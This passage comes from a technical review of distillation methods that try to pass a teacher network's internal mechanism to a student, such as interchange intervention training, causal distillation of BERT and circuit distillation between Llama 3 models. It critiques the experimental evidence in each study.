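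The network's output differs from the algorithm's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one of the failed swaps fixed all six. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses the same score to test how well simple algorithms describe the language model Alpaca.

Geiger and colleagues also compared training a network to hold certain values with training it to use them. Each image shows four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The researchers wanted an image classifier to keep each digit's identity in the corresponding quarter of an early layer. One version had to make each digit linearly decodable from its quarter, much as a matching loss with a linear projector would require. Other versions trained on swaps. The test images put digits in positions where they had not appeared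 during training.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Interchange accuracy, training images (%) | Interchange accuracy, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Labels and decodable digits | 0.0 | 89.4 | 20.5 |
| Activation swaps within the same quarter | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| Activation swaps within and between quarters | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Quarters of the images swapped instead | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |

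Making the digits decodable hardly changed the causal score. Swapping only within the same quarter produced nearly perfect causal agreement on the training images but very little on the test images, so a low interchange loss in training doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism on new inputs. Swapping parts of the images worked almost as well as swapping activations, but when BERT learned to compare sentences, mixing parts of the inputs gave excellent accuracy and very low interchange accuracy.

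In a third task, where a network had to follow written commands in a grid world, training it to make the relevant quantities decodable did help. Interchange accuracy on new colour combinations rose from 44.3% to 68.4%, compared with 70.6% for training on swaps. Training a network to hold the right values therefore sometimes, but not reliably, leads it to use them.

### Causal distillation of BERT

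Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, replaced the hand-written algorithm with a teacher. They call the loss DIITO, short for distillation interchange intervention training objective. Their illustration uses a teacher with six layers and a student with three, and pairs the student's second layer with the teacher's third and fourth. One training step goes as follows:

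1. Both networks read "The water ___ solid", and the program saves their activations for the second word, "water", at the paired layers.
2. Both networks read "I ate some ___", but the program overwrites the activations for the second word, "ate", with the saved ones.
3. The teacher now fills the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad".
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its word probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

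If $S(x_1 \to x_2)$ is the student's output on $x_2$ after it receives its own activations from $x_1$, and $T(x_1 \to x_2)$ is the same for the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIITO}} = \sum_{x_1,\,x_2} \mathrm{CE}\big(S(x_1 \to x_2),\; T(x_1 \to x_2)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the two sets of softened probabilities. Each network receives only its own activations, so the loss never compares a student activation with a teacher activation and needs no projector. The gradient flows back through both of the student's runs, so training changes how the student computes the swapped activations as well as how it uses them.

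The main experiments used the twelve-layer BERT as the teacher and a student with six layers copied from it. Each training step picked one student layer at random and swapped the activations for 30% of the words. The baseline was a student trained on the same text with DistilBERT's three losses, including the cosine loss on the last hidden states. The comparison therefore measures what causal matching adds to a weak form of feature matching. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts missing words, so lower is better.

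| Losses | Perplexity | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT's three losses | 15.69 ± 1.51 | 75.80 ± 0.42 |
| Plus swaps at the middle layer | 14.32 ± 0.12 | 76.71 ± 0.47 |
| Plus swaps pairing early student layers with late teacher layers | 14.93 ± 0.23 | 76.80 ± 0.34 |
| Plus swaps at all layers | 13.59 ± 0.25 | 76.67 ± 0.21 |
| Plus swaps at all layers and a cosine loss after each swap | 13.45 ± 0.19 | 77.14 ± 0.37 |

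The ranges are standard deviations over repeated runs. Wu and colleagues also report that their student keeps 97% of the original DistilBERT's GLUE score with 97% less training data. But the baseline keeps 95% with the same reduction, so causal matching accounts for little of the retained score.

The researchers measured only the students' performance. They didn't report interchange accuracy or any other test of whether the finished students respond to new swaps as the teacher does, even though several of them had also worked on the paper that introduced the score. The students were trained to match the teacher's responses to swaps, so they probably match them better than the baseline does, but the results don't show how much better.

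The gains could also come simply from the extra teacher outputs that each swap gives the student to learn from. No control student received the same number of extra outputs without the swaps. The third row of the table, which pairs a layer near the end of the teacher with an early student layer, also makes it less likely that matching causal roles explains all of the gains. After a change to one word, the teacher has only a layer or two left for that change to affect the other words, whereas the student has several. The two layers can hardly have the same role, yet pairing them raised the GLUE score as much as the more sensible pairings did. Pairing all the layers in order did, however, give better perplexity.

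A student with a perfect DIITO score could still organise its vectors differently from the teacher, because each swap replaces a word's entire vector of 768 numbers and tests only what that vector passes on to later layers. In the toy example, every student passes when the whole hidden layer is swapped. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines finer swaps that exchange a quantity spread over many units. To use them in distillation, a researcher would have to decide which quantities correspond in the two networks, and a flexible learned map could make almost any pair appear to agree.

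Two later methods use related losses. *CAuSE* (2025) aims to explain a classifier's decisions in words, and penalises differences between two networks' outputs after corresponding swaps in both. *MCD* (2026), which trains models that process images and text, removes a piece of evidence from the prompt and trains the student's prediction to change as the teacher's does. This tests behaviour causally but changes only the input, so the student can still reach the same response through different internal steps.

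### Matching attention heads in a known circuit

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace match individual attention heads instead of whole word vectors. Their teacher is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the students are the 1-billion and 3-billion versions. In one task, the model reads which object is in each of several boxes and must name what is in one of them. In the other, it must work out what a character believes, for example where Sarah will look for a book that Tom moved while she was away.

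Earlier work had identified the teacher's circuit for the box task, and Wadhwa and colleagues used activation patching to find the important heads for the belief task. To pair heads in the two models, they replace each head's activation with its average and measure the model's performance $P$. They define the effects of a student head $h_s$ and a teacher head $h_t$ as

$$\Delta_s = P_s - P_s(\text{without } h_s), \qquad \Delta_t = P_s - P_t(\text{without } h_t)$$

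and pair each student head with the teacher head that minimises $|\Delta_s - \Delta_t|$. Both effects are measured from the student's normal performance, $P_s$, so it cancels:

$$|\Delta_s - \Delta_t| = |P_t(\text{without } h_t) - P_s(\text{without } h_s)|$$

The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, rather than heads whose removal lowers their accuracy by the same amount. On the box task, the 1B student starts at 0.68 accuracy and the teacher at 0.85. A student head whose removal has no effect would ideally be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points, to 0.68.

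Even a corrected rule would pair heads by a single number. Removing a head that finds the right box could lower performance by ten points, and so could removing a head that copies the object's name, so the rule could pair them despite their different roles. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the pairing as heuristic.

The training loss is the task loss plus a penalty for low CKA between paired heads:

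$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.5 \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \mathrm{CKA})$$

CKA compares the two heads' outputs over a batch of prompts, taken at the last word of each prompt. Training changes only the weights of the student's circuit heads, including key and value weights that some of them share with other heads.

For the random control, Wadhwa and colleagues paired each of the teacher's circuit heads with a random student head. For the whole-layer control, they took each student layer that contained a circuit head and used the CKA loss to match its full attention output to that of the teacher layer at the same relative depth. The whole-layer control trained the same weights as the main method and is their closest experiment to ordinary feature matching.

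| Student | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Task loss | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Paired heads, no task loss | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Task loss and random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Task loss and whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Task loss and paired heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
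| Output distillation, all weights trained | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's own fine-tuning, no distillation | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The teacher scored 0.85 on boxes and 0.76 on beliefs. Matching paired heads helped more than matching whole layers in all four columns, although the difference for the 3B student on beliefs was not statistically significant. The significance tests compare answers to individual questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the students were retrained.

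The comparison with whole layers may also favour paired heads because the loss is summed over pairs. On the box task, the 1B student has 34 pairs of heads but only 13 pairs of layers. With a weight of 0.5 on each pair, the matching term can reach 17 for heads but only 6.5 for layers. A fairer control would tune the weight separately for each method.

Training the students to match the teacher's heads without a task loss barely improved their performance on the box task and made them worse at the belief task. If high CKA between paired heads were enough to give a student the teacher's mechanism, this training should have helped.

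The last row of the table weakens accuracy as evidence of transfer. Wadhwa and colleagues had fine-tuned the box teacher on arithmetic, which earlier work had found to strengthen the box-tracking circuit, and had trained the belief teacher to follow instructions. Students given the same training without distillation did about as well as the circuit-distilled students in three of the four columns. Circuit distillation was clearly better only for the 1B student on beliefs.

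When Wadhwa and colleagues disabled all the heads outside the circuit, the circuit-distilled 3B student still had some advantage. It scored 0.79 on boxes, compared with 0.75 for the student fine-tuned on arithmetic and 0.81 for the teacher. So the task was somewhat more concentrated in the chosen heads, as one might expect when training changes only those heads.

### Tests of the 1B student's mechanism

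Wadhwa and colleagues also looked inside the 1B student on box prompts that they had not used for training:

| Measure | Before training | Task loss | Task loss and paired heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of causal scores with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA was specific to the chosen pairs. CKA between the same student heads and other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed at 0.30 to 0.35, and whole-layer matching raised CKA for the chosen pairs to only 0.45. But the loss rewarded CKA directly, so the rise mainly shows that training worked and that the improvement carried over to new prompts. The DistilGPT-2 heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched to GPT-2's name movers also had moderate CKA with them, but did not perform the same function.

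The other two measures are better evidence because they were not part of the loss. Some heads in the teacher attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the requested box and fetch its name. The paired student heads did this more strongly after circuit distillation. The CKA loss may have encouraged this indirectly, since a head's output depends on where it attends. The result also covers only three of the 34 pairs, chosen because both heads in each pair were already among the 20 most important fetching heads in their own models.

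The causal scores come closest to a test of shared mechanism. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a corrupted prompt and measured how much less probable the correct answer became. They ranked the student's heads by this effect and compared the ranking with that of the paired teacher heads. Training with paired heads raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.55, while training on the task loss alone raised it only to 0.27. So the matching term seems to have made the student's most important heads correspond better to the teacher's.

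With only 34 pairs, both correlations are imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.55, and from slightly below zero to 0.56 for the correlation of 0.27. The intervals overlap, but both students were tested on the same pairs, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than the overlap suggests.

The trained circuit's share of the most important heads changed less. Before training, all 20 of the most important heads at the last word belonged to the circuit. After head matching, 18 did, and after training on the task alone, 16 did. By this measure, neither student came to rely more on the circuit.

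The ranking also compares only how much each head matters. Two heads can affect the probability of the right answer equally while doing different jobs. A stricter test would swap the activations of paired heads between two box prompts and check whether the student and teacher change to the same wrong answer. DIITO uses this kind of comparison as a training loss.

The pairing rule was meant to find heads of similar causal importance, but the paired heads' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.18 before training, which raises doubts about the pairing. The pairing and the scores used different measures, one that removes a head completely and one that changes only its direct contribution to the output. Even so, much of the agreement appeared after the pairs had been chosen, so the CKA loss may have given some student heads new roles instead of strengthening old ones.

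The causal test doesn't include the student trained on whole layers, so it can't show whether ordinary feature matching would have had a similar effect. It also doesn't include the student fine-tuned on arithmetic without distillation. If that student's causal scores also became more like the teacher's, the arithmetic fine-tuning that both students received would be a simpler explanation than transfer from the teacher.

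Wadhwa and colleagues state that their method needs access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit and a student that already has a weak version of the ability. The last condition makes the results hard to interpret as transfer. The 3B student started at 0.72 on the box task, where random guessing would score 0.14, so it probably already had much of the necessary circuit. All the models are from the Llama 3 family, and it isn't clear that heads would correspond as well between less closely related models.

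Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learn a matrix that converts the importance scores of all the components in a small model into predicted scores for a larger one, rather than pairing heads by one number. They train the matrix by restoring components in the larger model according to the predictions and checking whether this recovers its normal output. In transfers from the 1B to the 3B Llama 3 model, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average for tasks left out of training, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random ones. Shuffling the matrix's columns lowered the scores to between 0.25 and 0.30.

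This is good evidence that the important components of related models correspond to some extent. The method worked less well in the Qwen 2.5 family and when the models differed more in size. It predicts which components matter but doesn't show that any two do the same job, so it would only partly improve the pairing in circuit distillation.

### Why random pairs hurt when reversed layers help

In *Circuit Distillation*, random pairing left every student less accurate than it was before training. But Yu and colleagues found that matching layers in reverse order usually helped. In *RAIL-KD*, Haidar, Anchuri and colleagues (2021) also improved students by choosing teacher layers at random, though they kept the chosen layers in order. They credit the improvement to regularisation.

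A bad random draw is unlikely to explain the harm. Random controls can be unstable. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), five random sets of heads in one audio language model scored from 0.008 to 0.650 on the same steering test. *Circuit Distillation* reports only one result for random pairs per student and task. But accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.15 compared with the task loss in all four cases, so the direction of the effect is probably right, though its size may be wrong.

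A likelier explanation is that the students in *Circuit Distillation* could already do the task, and the random targets interfered with heads they relied on. The students that gained most from reversed matching had started with random weights, so they had no working circuit to damage. Reversed matching did sometimes lower accuracy in better students, such as the nine-layer BERT students.

The frozen weights may have made the damage worse. When the whole student trains, later layers can adapt to unusual features in earlier layers. In *Circuit Distillation*, most of the network is frozen and stays tuned to the heads' original outputs. The matching term is also large compared with the task loss. With 34 pairs at a CKA of 0.37, it starts at about 10.7, whereas a model that guessed evenly among seven objects would have a task loss of 1.9.

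Layer outputs and head outputs also differ as targets. A transformer's layers all add to the same running total, so even the wrong layer contains much of the information in the right one. A single head's output is narrower and may contain only the information its role requires. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) complicates this explanation by showing that many heads within a layer of GPT-2 XL have similar attention patterns. Random pairing should do little harm if most heads were interchangeable. But heads with similar attention patterns can still pass on different information, and the heads in a circuit were selected because they matter.

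*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) helps separate these explanations. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads hospital discharge summaries and chooses diagnosis codes. Saha Roy ranked the teacher's attention heads by their causal effect on each choice, then trained students to attend to the same passages that the top heads attended to when the teacher chose a code. The loss pools attention across many heads in each model, so student heads don't need to be paired one to one with teacher heads.

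After training, Saha Roy identified the student's own 40 most important heads again and copied their outputs into a run on another patient's summary. The score is the share of the original choice that this restored. For SmolLM3-3B, a student from a different model family, the results on choices between similar codes were:

| Training | Share of the choice restored |
|---|---|
| None | 0.416 |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 0.476 |
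| Reasoning, plus attention of the teacher's top heads | 0.771 |
| Reasoning, plus attention of unselected teacher heads | 0.407 to 0.464 |
| Reasoning, plus attention at random positions, on the student's top heads | 0.304 |
| Reasoning, plus attention at random positions, on random student heads | 0.385 and 0.394 |

Irrelevant targets did the most damage when applied to heads the student already relied on. The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B as the student. Random positions lowered the score from 0.788 to 0.631 when the loss acted on the student's top heads, but the score was 0.863 when the loss acted on random heads. This supports the idea that random pairing in *Circuit Distillation* harmed the students by disrupting circuits they already had. Poor targets for less important heads may do no harm or even help as regularisation.

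The results also suggest that exact pairing matters less than *Circuit Distillation* implies. In SmolLM3-3B, supervising the 40 heads that most opposed the right choice restored 0.841 and 0.835 in two runs, at least as much as supervising the top 40. After training in those runs, most of the heads that carried the choice were not ones the loss had acted on. The teacher's heads had to be relevant, but the function could end up in student heads other than the supervised ones.

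Saha Roy doesn't claim that the student copied the teacher's algorithm. The score shows that a few student heads account for more of the choice, which could be true even if they compute it differently from the teacher. On three other measures of mechanism, the student did not differ from students trained on the reasoning alone. Accuracy didn't differ either when they were trained at the same numerical precision. In a programming task, supervising random heads restored more than supervising the selected ones.

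The study also tested a generic loss that trains the student to match the teacher's attention and hidden features. For Qwen3-4B, adding this loss lowered the score for choosing the right codes from 0.187, with training on the reasoning alone, to 0.153. It also made the student slightly less likely to favour the teacher's choice between similar codes, from 79.1% of the time to 77.1%.

### Targets that the student can use

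Shi and colleagues found that replacing a student's hidden states with close approximations could still disrupt its output, and their distillation method, OPMD, is designed to avoid this. They freeze both models and train projectors that add information from the teacher's hidden states to the student's. The projectors learn to make the student's final output resemble the teacher's, so they must provide information in a form the student's later layers can use. Shi and colleagues then train the student to produce the improved hidden states by itself, on text it has written. The teacher and projectors supply the targets for this training, but the finished student runs without them.

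They tested a small Qwen3 student on competition maths problems, where it scored 14.53% before training:

| Training | Qwen3-4B teacher (%) | Maths-trained teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output distillation | 35.31 | 33.12 |
| Matching hidden states through a fixed alignment | 33.28 | 29.68 |
| OPMD | 39.07 | 40.16 |

The maths-trained teacher scored much higher than the other teacher (91.56% against 66.09%), but only OPMD, of these three methods, produced a better student from the stronger teacher. The result supports choosing targets by their effect on the output. It doesn't show that the student computes like the teacher, because the projectors adapt the targets to the way the student already processes information. The student's later layers might use the added information quite differently from the teacher's.

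Shi and colleagues looked for signs of mechanism by copying some of the trained student's layers into the original student. The original student scored 31.88% with only layers 1 to 7 copied and 34.06% with only layers 8 to 14 copied, compared with 40.68% for the fully trained student. On two selected problems, the student with layers 8 to 14 copied usually took the same approach as the fully trained student but made more mistakes. These tests compare versions of the student with each other, not with the teacher, and Shi and colleagues state that the two problems don't establish causal mechanisms.
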